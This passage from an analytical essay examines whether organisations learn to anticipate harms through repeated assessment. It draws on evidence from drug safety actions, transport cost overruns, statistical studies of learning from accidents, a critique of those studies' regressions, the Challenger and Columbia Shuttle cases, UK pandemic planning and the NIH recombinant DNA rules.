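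The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated an exercise of this kind between 1988 and 1990, and a second, called ASSURANCE, about ten years later. In ASSURANCE, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The facility had both refrigerated and pressurised tanks (*EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*). The organisers compared the analyses stage by stage to find where the differences arose and how they might affect decisions.

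The second round was meant to explain why analysts disagreed in the late 1990s, not to measure how much they had improved since the first. A narrower spread of results would not prove that they had improved, because the teams might just have bought the same software or copied failure rates from the same handbook. A stricter test of whether practice helps would have experienced and new teams assess the same plant without seeing each other's results, and would include hazards that the organisers already knew about from a real accident.

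### Safety problems after drug approval

Drug regulators assess hundreds of products by similar rules and keep watching them after approval, so their record is easier to study. Some side effects are too rare for a trial to reveal. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no case.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, cites a 2017 finding by Downing and colleagues that about a third of the new drugs American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. The most common action was a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The review also cites an earlier estimate that a new drug had a 20% chance of getting such a warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

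The later figure of a third includes more kinds of action than the earlier 20%, so the rise may not mean that regulators got worse. The share of drugs counted depends heavily on what qualifies as a safety action. Of 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, 36 (69%) later had some safety action, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label. Six drugs (12%) received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

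The kind of drug and the route to approval also affect these figures. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approval to more safety problems later. Regulators may accept that risk when patients have few other treatments. A higher rate in a later decade could therefore reflect a deliberate choice to approve drugs sooner, better monitoring or poorer foresight, and these figures don't distinguish between them.

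A safety action also does not always mean that regulators failed to anticipate the problem. They may have suspected it at approval and asked the company to watch for it. To calculate the share of later warnings that reviewers had anticipated, researchers would have to compare each warning with the concerns reviewers recorded before approval. They could then see whether that share had risen from one decade to the next.

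### Seventy years of transport costs

Railway costs are useful for testing learning because almost every finished project has a final bill that researchers can compare with the estimate, although these costs are not harms in the same sense as an explosion. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the inflation-adjusted construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Actual costs were higher in 86% of projects and exceeded the estimates by an average of 28%. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

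Flyvbjerg and colleagues then tested whether forecasters had improved by plotting the overruns against the year of the decision. They found no significant trend among the 111 projects with a known decision date (p = 0.22), or when they used the year of completion, which was available for 246 projects (p = 0.28). They concluded that underestimation was of the same order as it had been 10, 30 and 70 years earlier.

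The data count against a large improvement, but a p-value of 0.28 doesn't rule out a small one. Individual overruns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. If researchers split 246 such projects into an earlier and a later half, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points in the average overrun. They would probably detect a fall from 35% to 21%, but could easily miss one from 30% to 25%. Benjamin and colleagues report a similar finding by researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, that the accuracy of cost reserves for 34 space missions had not improved in 20 years.

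### Incentives to underestimate

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest mistakes could not explain this record, because they should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improve. They thought it more likely that promoters knew the costs and understated them to get projects approved. Low estimates help a city compete for limited government money and create work for engineers and builders, while the penalties for being wrong are small. On this view, promoters learned from experience that underestimating costs works in their favour.

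Interviews by the American planning researcher Martin Wachs support part of the argument. He spoke to officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport projects, and several admitted adjusting forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts for a politician who wanted a project to start. But Wachs studied only a few projects, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledged that their own statistics did not conclusively prove lying.

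The incentive to underestimate costs may also explain the difference between roads and railways. American states receive most highway money by formula, so they have less reason to make a road look cheap, whereas rail projects often have to compete for funds or win a vote. But the costs of railways and tunnels may also be harder to estimate, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

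Selection could produce the same bias without any dishonesty. Suppose ten possible rail lines would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate their costs at between $80 million and $120 million. If a government builds the three with the lowest estimates, all three will probably run over budget, even though the ten estimates were right on average. Better forecasting would reduce this bias, but some would remain unless somebody adjusted for how the government chose the lines.

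Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected optimism as the main cause of underestimated transport costs because they considered it unlikely that a whole profession would fail to learn from its mistakes over 70 years. This assumes that people improve with repeated assessment, which is the question here. Returning volunteers in the forecasting tournament did no better than newcomers, even though they had prompt and clear feedback. A transport planner may wait ten years for the final bill and have changed jobs by then. Planners' persistent errors are therefore weaker evidence of lying than they would be if planners saw their results quickly.

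Poor feedback and bad incentives need different remedies. If planners underestimate costs because they are too optimistic, a record of past overruns should help them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that nobody can predict which geological or safety problem a tunnel project will have, but past projects show how much such problems usually cost. If promoters understate costs deliberately, that record may not help unless someone else makes the estimate or the promoters have to pay for the overrun.

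The same question arises when an organisation assesses the safety of something it wants to approve. NASA managers estimated the Shuttle's risk of failure to be a thousand times lower than its engineers did, even though they had better access to those engineers than any outsider. Feynman could not tell whether the managers had exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability for outsiders or for themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, as saying that statistics "don't count for anything". More practice at assessment would have done little to change the decisions of people who held that view.

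## Accident statistics and organisational experience

Accident records can also show whether organisations learn, even where nobody wrote a risk assessment. If organisations learn from accidents, those that have had them should have fewer later, other things being equal. This mainly tests whether organisations can prevent known harms from recurring, not whether they foresee new ones.

US airlines became much safer as they gained experience. According to figures that Haunschild and Sullivan reproduced, Delta had 10.9 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 1.6 in 1981–86. Alaska Airlines' rate fell from 95.5 to 3.3. But aircraft and regulation also changed over those decades, so these declines don't show how much the airlines learned from their own accidents. Researchers try to separate these influences with regressions, statistical models that estimate how an outcome varies with several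 factors at once.

The table summarises four of the main studies. Haunschild and Sullivan studied airlines, and Peter Madsen studied coal mines in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009). Madsen and Vinit Desai studied rocket launches in a 2010 paper, which strategy+business summarised in *Making the Most of Failure*. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, covers drug companies.

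| Industry | Sample | Period | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | 310 airlines, 1,346 accidents and incidents | 1983–1997 | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | Lower rates after accidents with more varied causes |
| US coal mines | 20,864 mines, 938 fatal incidents | 1983–2006 | Fatal accidents | 85% lower risk at the same mine for two years |
| Orbital launches | Over 4,600 launches, 426 failures | 1957–2004 | Launch failure | Lower risk for organisations that had failed before |
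| Drug companies | 146 companies, 48 with serious errors | 1997–2004 | Patent applications, drug tests and articles about trials | A shift towards safety that later faded |

### Accidents with varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether repeated accidents with the same cause are easier to understand and harder to ignore, or whether varied causes instead lead investigators to look beyond the pilot's mistake for a deeper problem.

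An airline executive gave them an example of the second. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the aircraft, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on another aircraft's engines, which lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realised that its emphasis on leaving on time had contributed to both.

To measure variety, the researchers sorted causes into 23 categories and calculated an index:

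H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with two mechanical errors and one pilot error scores 0.64. An accident with one mechanical, one pilot and one maintenance error scores 1.10. The researchers combined each airline's scores from the previous three years, giving recent accidents more weight.

Airlines averaged 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Those whose individual accidents had causes one standard deviation more varied later had 0.9 fewer per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety across an airline's accidents was associated with 1.7 fewer.

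The effect of the number of past accidents was less clear. Airlines that had had more accidents went on to have lower accident rates, but this effect roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant once Haunschild and Sullivan accounted for variety across accidents. The two measures are hard to separate because an airline that has had many accidents has usually had many kinds of accident. The correlation between the measures was 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

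Having more errors of a particular type did not reduce an airline's later errors of that type, except in accidents with a single cause. An airline may therefore fix a simple fault and still suffer from the same kind of error when it combines with others, which is discouraging even for the prevention of known harms.

### Learning from other organisations' accidents

Airlines with many types of aircraft gained little from the variety of their own accidents. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry flew more miles, possibly because of lessons from other airlines, pressure from regulators or better technology. Companies can easily miss each other's lessons. Investigators of the 2000 Concorde crash found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them.

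In coal mining, a fatal accident reduced the risk of another at any American mine by about 2.5% to 3%, according to BYU, the university where Madsen worked. This could prevent more accidents than the 85% reduction at the mine that had the accident. An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so its risk over two years is about 0.8%, and cutting that by 85% would prevent fewer than 0.01 accidents. Nationally, there were about 39 fatal incidents a year, so a 3% reduction lasting one year would prevent about one.

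It is hard to tell whether that reduction came from learning, because anything that made all mines safer after a disaster, such as stricter inspections, could have the same effect. Madsen found that the benefit to other mines grew after three or four years, and thought tighter regulation was the likely reason.

Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* distinguishes four ways American freight railways can learn from accidents. A railway can investigate its own accidents, copy another railway's response, adopt an outside investigator's recommendations or follow new rules that address patterns across the industry. The last two depend on an outside body that examines accidents and shares its findings, so an organisation that reviews only its own assessments would miss these lessons.

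### How quickly lessons fade

The reduction in risk at a mine after a fatal accident lasted about two years, then faded, and was gone after about five. A minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by only 7%, and that effect lasted a year. Madsen suggested that workers took the lessons with them when they left. Each year, 37% of workers in the industry left their jobs. If every worker was equally likely to leave, only 40% of those present at an accident would remain after two years, and 10% after five.

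The 85% figure probably depends on very few repeat accidents. At the average rate, 938 mines would have a total of about 7.5 fatal accidents in two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Larger or more dangerous mines would have more, but the numbers would still be small. A mine that closed or cut production after a disaster could also have fewer accidents without learning anything.

Madsen and Desai estimated that, after one year, launch organisations still had 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures but only 34% of what they had gained from successes. At those rates, organisations would lose half the knowledge from a failure in about six years and half the knowledge from a success in less than eight months. Madsen and Desai inferred these rates from changes in performance and did not test what anyone remembered.

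They illustrated the difference with two Space Shuttle flights. When Atlantis lost a piece of foam in 2002 but completed its mission, NASA investigated very little. After similar damage destroyed Columbia in 2003, investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. CU Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that Desai advised organisations to study near misses too, rather than wait for major failures.

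### The cycle of learning and forgetting

Haunschild and colleagues argued that organisations can go through this process repeatedly. A serious error makes managers concentrate on safety and pay less attention to innovation or efficiency. As the memory of the error weakens, managers return to those other goals, and eventually another error follows. They developed the theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies.

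UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* describes a study of how drug companies responded to serious errors, defined as a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a regulator's refusal to approve a drug. After such an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. These changes faded over time. The researchers' explanations included staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency after a period without serious errors.

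The evidence for a full cycle is weaker than the evidence for the shift towards safety. Patents and trials show where a company spent its effort, not how many harms it anticipated. Some of the extra testing may have been a response to the problem drug, so a decline after the company solved the problem would not necessarily mean it was forgetting. Eight years is also a short time to see one company learn, forget and learn again.

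Putting safety first can also have drawbacks. The American Bazaar (2024) quotes Anand, who studied product recalls with Mukherjee, as warning that retreating from innovation may reduce failures in the short run but make a company less competitive later.

In *Change at Last, but When Does Change Last?* (2024), Madsen and Desai linked how long lessons from a failure last to how complex the failure was, how far the company was to blame and whether staff still used related routines. They argued that such conditions can keep reminding people of the failure after their attention starts to drift. This suggests that a lesson may last longer when it is part of a procedure people use every week than when it is in an accident report they read once.

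### Finding learning where none exists

Bennett and Snyder (2017) challenged the statistics behind much of this research in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. They noticed that regressions usually showed organisations learning from failure, while researchers who observed workplaces, including hospitals, found that this was rare. They suspected that a common type of regression was part of the reason. It predicts whether the next attempt will fail from the number of earlier successes and the number of earlier failures:

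chance of failure = a + b₁ × (earlier successes) + b₂ × (earlier failures)

A negative b₂ seems to show that each failure makes the next one less likely. To test the method, Bennett and Snyder simulated data in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so learning was impossible.

In their main example, which happened to contain six failures, the regression estimated b₂ at −0.031. Taken literally, this means each failure reduced the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, which is more than the entire 1% risk. The estimate of b₁ was positive, as if success made people careless. Both estimates were statistically significant.

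A shorter series makes the reason easier to see. Suppose an organisation makes ten attempts and fails on the third and eighth. Each half has one failure, and a line fitted to failures against attempt number is flat. The table groups the attempts by the number of earlier failures.

| Earlier failures | Outcomes in order | Earlier successes at each attempt | Slope of failure on earlier successes |
|---|---|---|---|
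| 0 | Success, success, failure | 0, 1, 2 | +0.50 |
| 1 | Four successes, then failure | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | +0.20 |
| 2 | Success, success | 6, 7 | 0 |

A new group starts after each failure, so a group can contain at most one failure, which must come last. If successes came before it, the failure occurs at the group's highest count of earlier successes, so the fitted line must slope upwards. Only the final group can end without a failure, and if it does, its line is flat.

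Combining the groups gives a positive slope, so the estimated risk appears to rise with each success. But failures did not actually become more common, so the model has to lower the estimated risk after each failure. Fitting the full regression to these ten attempts gives:

chance of failure = 0.08 + 0.24 × (earlier successes) − 0.83 × (earlier failures)

In the model, each failure therefore appears to reduce the risk by 83 percentage points, although nothing improved. Success would also appear to increase the risk, which a researcher could easily attribute to complacency.

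Bennett and Snyder wrote that the slope on successes must be positive whatever process produced the data. This claim is too strong for the usual regression, which assumes that every extra failure has the same effect. For example, if three failures come first and five successes follow, the slope on successes is slightly negative. The problem is still serious, because the positive slope appears in ordinary random data.

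### The random walk among the predictors

A second problem makes these false results look more certain than they are. If you toss a coin repeatedly and keep a running total, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails, the total is a random walk. Each toss changes the total permanently, so it tends to move further from zero as the tosses continue.

A running count of failures contains a similar random walk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failure, an organisation would expect about five failures after 500 attempts. If it has had eight through bad luck, the three extra remain in the count from then on.

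Researchers usually call a coefficient significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance should produce such a result only 5% of the time. Bennett and Snyder explained that this rule fails when a predictor is a random walk. In their repeated simulations without learning, coefficients passed the test at least about half the time.

Larger samples still produced false evidence of learning. Replacing the count of successes with the total number of attempts did too, because attempts are successes plus failures. Using the organisation's age instead also produced false evidence.

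### What liver transplants showed

Bennett and Snyder then examined American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. About 1% of transplants failed. They first used the common regression on 41,704 transplants at 99 centres, adjusting for the year and the centre. Each earlier death seemed to reduce the risk of another by 0.17 percentage points.

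Replacing the real deaths with random ones, so that the data contained no learning, produced an apparent reduction of 0.35 points, twice as large as the reduction found with the real deaths. A researcher who saw only the result from the real deaths might have concluded that hospitals were learning.

Bennett and Snyder proposed counting only the failures in a fixed number of recent attempts. Old failures then drop out of the count, so it does not become a random walk. In simulations without learning, this method estimated an average effect of zero. When they made each recent failure reduce the risk by one percentage point, the method estimated the same reduction on average.

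A simple analysis of about 111,600 transplants used only the outcome of the previous operation. After a death, the next patient's risk of death was about 0.7 percentage points higher. The estimate was imprecise, and the risk after a death could have been anywhere from 1% to 2.5%. Deaths in the nine operations before the previous one generally had no clear association with the next patient's survival.

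This is evidence only against rapid learning. Transplants at a centre were on average about nine days apart, so ten of them covered roughly three months. A hospital might need longer to investigate a death, change its procedures and train its staff. The data also covered whole centres, so they could not show whether individual surgeons improved.

### Which earlier results remain credible

Bennett and Snyder gave four examples of earlier studies with similar regressions. Madsen and Desai's launch study and a 2013 study of heart surgeons by Staats and Gino counted past successes and failures. Baum and Dahlin's 2007 railway study used operating and accident experience, while Haunschild and Sullivan used past accidents and airline age. Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse these studies and acknowledged that differences between the models might reduce the problem.

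The launch study's main result, that failures improved later performance and successes did little, needs the most caution because it is close to the pattern the flawed method can produce by itself. Madsen and Desai did give older experience less weight, which might have made their counts less like a random walk, but checking this would require running their exact model on simulated launches. The surgeon study found the opposite pattern, with surgeons learning more from their own successes, so the flaw does not easily explain its result.

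The random-walk problem matters less for the airline study, because Haunschild and Sullivan counted only accidents from the previous three years. Their main result also concerned the variety of causes, not the number of accidents. But variety and number were closely related, and an airline that had three unusually bad years by chance would probably improve even if it learned nothing. The coal-mine study was not among the four examples, but that doesn't show its method was sound.

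Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal. The journal *Strategy Science* gave the critique its 2026 best paper award. The announcement, Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, suggests that the same flaw could affect research on company mergers, alliances and managers' careers.

Some studies avoid at least part of the problem. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, looked at what happened to mines after a disaster nearby, so a mine's own run of luck cannot create the effect. Productivity fell by 11% in the second year after a disaster, which suggests that managers gave up some output to avoid accidents. That may save lives, but it is different from finding a safer way to work at the same speed.

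*The effect of failure on performance over time* covers 4,306 heart operations at a European hospital over five years. After a patient died, surgical teams performed worse in the short term but better in the long term. The short-term decline was smaller in teams whose members knew each other well. The study measured performance by how long later patients stayed in hospital, not by whether they died, so the grouping problem in the ten-attempt example does not apply in the same way. A short-term decline followed by later improvement would fit Bennett and Snyder's failure to find any improvement over the next few transplants.

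Other recent work suggests that people do not always learn from failure. Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2024 that heart surgeons eventually stopped learning from their failures, although surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn reached that point later. The study used accumulated failures as a predictor, so the critique may apply to it too. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on film crews, which break up after each project. Teams whose members had a history of flops tended to make less profitable films. This does not prove that the members learned nothing, since less talented people might have more flops throughout their careers, but it gives no sign that failure helped them.

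### Familiar accidents and new ones

Even a real fall in an organisation's accident total can hide a rise in accidents of new kinds. Suppose a company has eight accidents of familiar kinds and two of new kinds in one decade, then three of familiar kinds and four of new kinds in the next. Its total falls from ten to seven, although accidents of new kinds have doubled.

Attention to one kind of failure can also make others more likely. *Driven to Distraction* examined accident reports from American natural gas pipeline operators between 2002 and 2012. After failures due to human error, operators had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. The study attributed this to limited attention, since people concentrating on human error had less time for other hazards. Those hazards were not necessarily new, but an organisation that neglects hazards it has already identified is unlikely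 to search well for new ones.

National pipeline figures show a similar difference between particular causes and the total. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that federal safety requirements had kept failures from corrosion and faulty materials low, but found no evidence that incidents overall had fallen. PBS reported that explosions and fires had risen steadily before 2003, and that a decade of effort in places where a pipeline failure was more likely to hurt people had then produced a slight levelling off.

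In the airline data, the causes of accidents became more varied between 1983 and 1997. Airlines may have removed the simpler causes and left complicated combinations of causes, or investigators may have started to record more causes for each accident. Neither explanation shows whether anyone had foreseen the combinations.

Organisations can still learn something new from failures. According to The American Bazaar, Anand and Mukherjee found that companies learned more from recalls that revealed a gap in their knowledge than from those that followed a slip. Companies with broad patent portfolios and more investment in research learned better from recalls. But a recall comes after the product has reached customers, so these companies learned from a harm they had failed to anticipate.

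To measure anticipation, researchers would have to separate the first accident of each kind from its repeats and check whether the organisation had listed that kind beforehand.

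## Case histories of organisations that assessed the same technology repeatedly

Accident investigators can read documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome, so a case history can show whether an organisation had listed a harm and how its assessment changed from one round to the next. Two unusually full records come from NASA, whose engineers and managers assessed two Space Shuttle faults for years before one destroyed Challenger in 1986 and the other destroyed Columbia in 2003.

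### O-rings before Challenger

The Space Shuttle's booster rockets were made of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as a backup, sealed each joint between segments. The nozzle at the bottom of each booster had a similar joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Before every flight, both organisations assessed the boosters in a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began with the contractor and ended at NASA headquarters.

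| Date | What engineers found | How Thiokol or NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol did not expect significant problems |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The top-level review for the next flight received no report of it |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the secondary ring might not seal | NASA reclassified the joint as lacking a reliable backup, then waived its rule requiring one |
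| February 1984 | Gas eroded rings in both boosters on one flight | NASA accepted that future flights might have some erosion |
| January 1985 | At the coldest launch so far, soot passed primary rings and heat reached a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | A primary ring from an April flight had never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary ring | NASA imposed a "launch constraint" and waived it for each later flight |

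NASA accepted the erosion in 1984 because Thiokol had calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure, so the margin was about 5%. The ring that engineers examined in June 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Thiokol's calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this ring had never sealed.

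That ring came from a nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that the result should also have made NASA doubt its calculation for the joints between segments. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, replied that a leak test at low pressure had failed to reveal a faulty ring, and that NASA had since raised the pressure. But the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, letting hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure on nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both organisations knew that the leak test could contribute to the erosion.

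In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, told the commission that he had written an internal memo requesting the closure "because I was asked to do it". Staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, and it did not come up as an open constraint in the review for Challenger's last flight. Managers later called the closure an error.

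The night before the launch on 28 January, Thiokol engineers warned that cold might stop the rings from sealing. Managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, but they left out the flights without damage. The commission included those flights and found heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

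NASA had also raised the leak-test pressure on the joints between segments before those four flights, which could explain some of the difference. But among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, the commission's records show damage on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warmer ones. Chance alone would produce that result about one time in 90. Both calculations somewhat overstate the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the data. Even so, NASA had these figures before Challenger took off with its joints at 31°F (−1°C).

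### The normalisation of deviance

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes a sequence she found in NASA's own documents, which repeated from launch to launch. Engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible sign of danger, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. If the next mission succeeded, their decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage, and over time they accepted more and more. Vaughan had initially suspected that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to their schedule, but the documents changed her mind.

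Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal, and they may follow every procedure as they do. For example, the commission was angry that Mulloy had waived the launch constraint, but Vaughan found that a constraint at NASA required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review.

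She also explained why nobody stopped the process. Budgets and schedules had made compromises between cost and safety part of ordinary engineering. The warning signs were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with damage, and frequent damage came to seem routine. Each higher level of review also received less information. Engineers at the lowest level might argue all day over thick packs of charts, while the top level was given two pages and ten minutes.

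The commission and Vaughan disagreed about whether managers had spent years overruling their engineers. Vaughan pointed out that the engineers who opposed the last launch had written the earlier charts that called the risk acceptable. She also complained that the commission had misrepresented a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a NASA engineer. Ray had written that making "no change" to the joint was unacceptable, not that the design itself was. The commission quoted Ray's words correctly in its detailed history, but its opening summary reported that engineers had judged the design unacceptable.

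Some engineers did object strongly. A 1979 NASA memo, which Ray wrote and his superior signed, called Thiokol's defence of the joint "completely unacceptable". Robert Ebeling of Thiokol thought by late 1985 that the company should stop shipping motors, but told the commission that he had not said so "to the right people". Vaughan's account explains well how careful people could follow the rules and still end up with a disaster, but it is less convincing as a claim that everyone agreed.

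### Foam before Columbia

NASA's original specifications did not allow foam from the Shuttle's external fuel tank to hit the orbiter. Debris damaged Columbia on the first flight in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off Atlantis, and a thick aluminium plate that happened to lie underneath may have prevented a burn-through. Reviewers still came to treat foam as a maintenance problem.

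The largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near the front of the tank. One hit a booster in October 2002. Managers had formally classed the earlier losses they knew about from that ramp as anomalies, but they did not do so this time. At the next flight review, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not lose foam on the coming flight. Investigators later found losses on seven of the 72 flights where photographs were good enough to check, or about 10%, so the risk was roughly ten times the estimate. NASA required engineers to revise a hazard analysis when a design changed, but not when something unexpected happened in flight. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's wing, and the orbiter broke up on its return.

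The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) asked how NASA could have forgotten the lessons of Challenger. NASA had made many of the changes the Challenger commission recommended, but managers undid them over time. Under pressure to save money, they moved work to contractors and cut safety staff. Seventeen years and 87 missions without a major accident made the remaining system look sound.

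One of the reforms after Challenger made the foam problem easier to overlook. NASA introduced the term "in-family" for problems within its past experience, so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. Foam strikes had happened so often that they were classed as in-family and got less attention. In both 1986 and 2003, managers expected worried engineers to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. In 2003, managers refused the engineers' request for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, although only pictures could have supplied that proof.

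NASA had prevented the known harm from recurring, since no O-ring failure destroyed another Shuttle, but it had not learned to recognise the same pattern in a different part. The board described that pattern as the normalisation of deviance. This is not independent support for Vaughan's theory because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that makes the comparison.

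### Britain's plans for a pandemic

British officials assess national risks, including pandemics, every few years. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) compares the worst-case scenarios in the assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, and covers exercises that tested the country's preparations between 2003 and 2018. The government had long practice at assessing the risk of pandemics when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

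NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts in England, summarised the flaws that the inquiry found. Officials relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and planned to deal with the effects of a disease rather than prevent its spread. They did not adequately consider how one emergency could set off another, or how long-term risks would affect vulnerable people. The risk assessment was also poorly connected to the plans for dealing with the risk.

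The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emerging Infectious Disease* is an extract from the 2019 assessment's entry on such diseases, which was separate from its entry on influenza. As with the South African horizon scan, a generous scorer could count this entry as anticipating Covid-19, but it was little use without suitable preparations. A country that expects a disease to spread regardless will plan for hospital beds and staff absence, but trying to stop the disease also requires tests and contact tracers. In its *Module 2 report*, the inquiry concluded that flawed planning had left the UK with a test and trace system that was inadequate for a pandemic.

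The years of preparation may also have made ministers too confident. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that Heather Hallett, the inquiry's chair, found that all four UK governments relied partly on "misleading assurances" that the country was properly prepared. They failed to appreciate the urgency in early 2020, although they knew that up to 80% of people could become infected in a reasonable worst case.

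The inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios. In response, the UK government announced a review of national resilience, set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, designed a programme of exercises and brought more outside challenge into the national risk assessment. Outside critics may question scenarios that officials have come to accept. The reforms are not yet evidence that officials have become better at anticipating harm, because NASA also made many changes after Challenger and still lost Columbia.

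The pandemic case can show how an assessment routine may fail. An organisation that keeps the same worst-case scenario from one assessment to the next can become well prepared for it and neglect a similar one. The case cannot show how well developers anticipate harms from their own products, because a pandemic is not a technology that an organisation designs and decides to release. One pandemic is also a single outcome, and the same officials might have looked far-sighted if influenza had come first.

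### Relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and harm people. Researchers paused some experiments and discussed the risks at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The next year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory precautions to ultrasecure facilities.

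NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA were difficult to change at first, because they did not provide for revisions and any proposal to relax them could look like a violation. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who was NIH's director at the time, recalls that the long struggle to revise them ended in December 1978. From then on, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months.

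In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a strain of bacteria that about 80% of all studies used (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH had also added 14 people to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. This mattered because biologists had an interest in looser rules. With more experience, scientists concluded that many of the feared laboratory risks were greatly overestimated or did not exist. By one later estimate, the early caution delayed the research by two or three years at most.

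NIH and NASA both relaxed a strict standard after a period without disaster, but on different evidence. Biologists found less danger than they had feared, and NIH paid for experiments to measure the risks directly. NASA kept finding damage that its engineers had not predicted, and raised the amount it would accept. The 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's last were also too few to rule out a risk as high as about 12% per flight, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

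A clean record would not have been enough for NIH either. Altered bacteria may cause no harm in a secure laboratory because they are harmless or because they are contained. Testing whether they can survive elsewhere or cause disease helps to distinguish between these explanations. Allowing most of the research to continue under containment also let scientists correct their overestimate of the risk, though they could learn much less about the experiments that NIH had banned.

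This is good evidence that an organisation can improve its estimate of a harm it has already listed, but it shows little about whether NIH became better at noticing harms it had not listed. The laboratory results also could not establish the risks of releasing altered organisms into the environment, a practice the early rules prohibited.

### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency collected many more case histories. Its 2001 volume has 14, including asbestos, benzene, mad cow disease and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The second volume added 20 historical and contemporary cases (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2013). Each author had to date the first plausible warning, trace how it was used, say where the knowledge came from, and weigh the pros and cons of acting, according to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment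 (2013).

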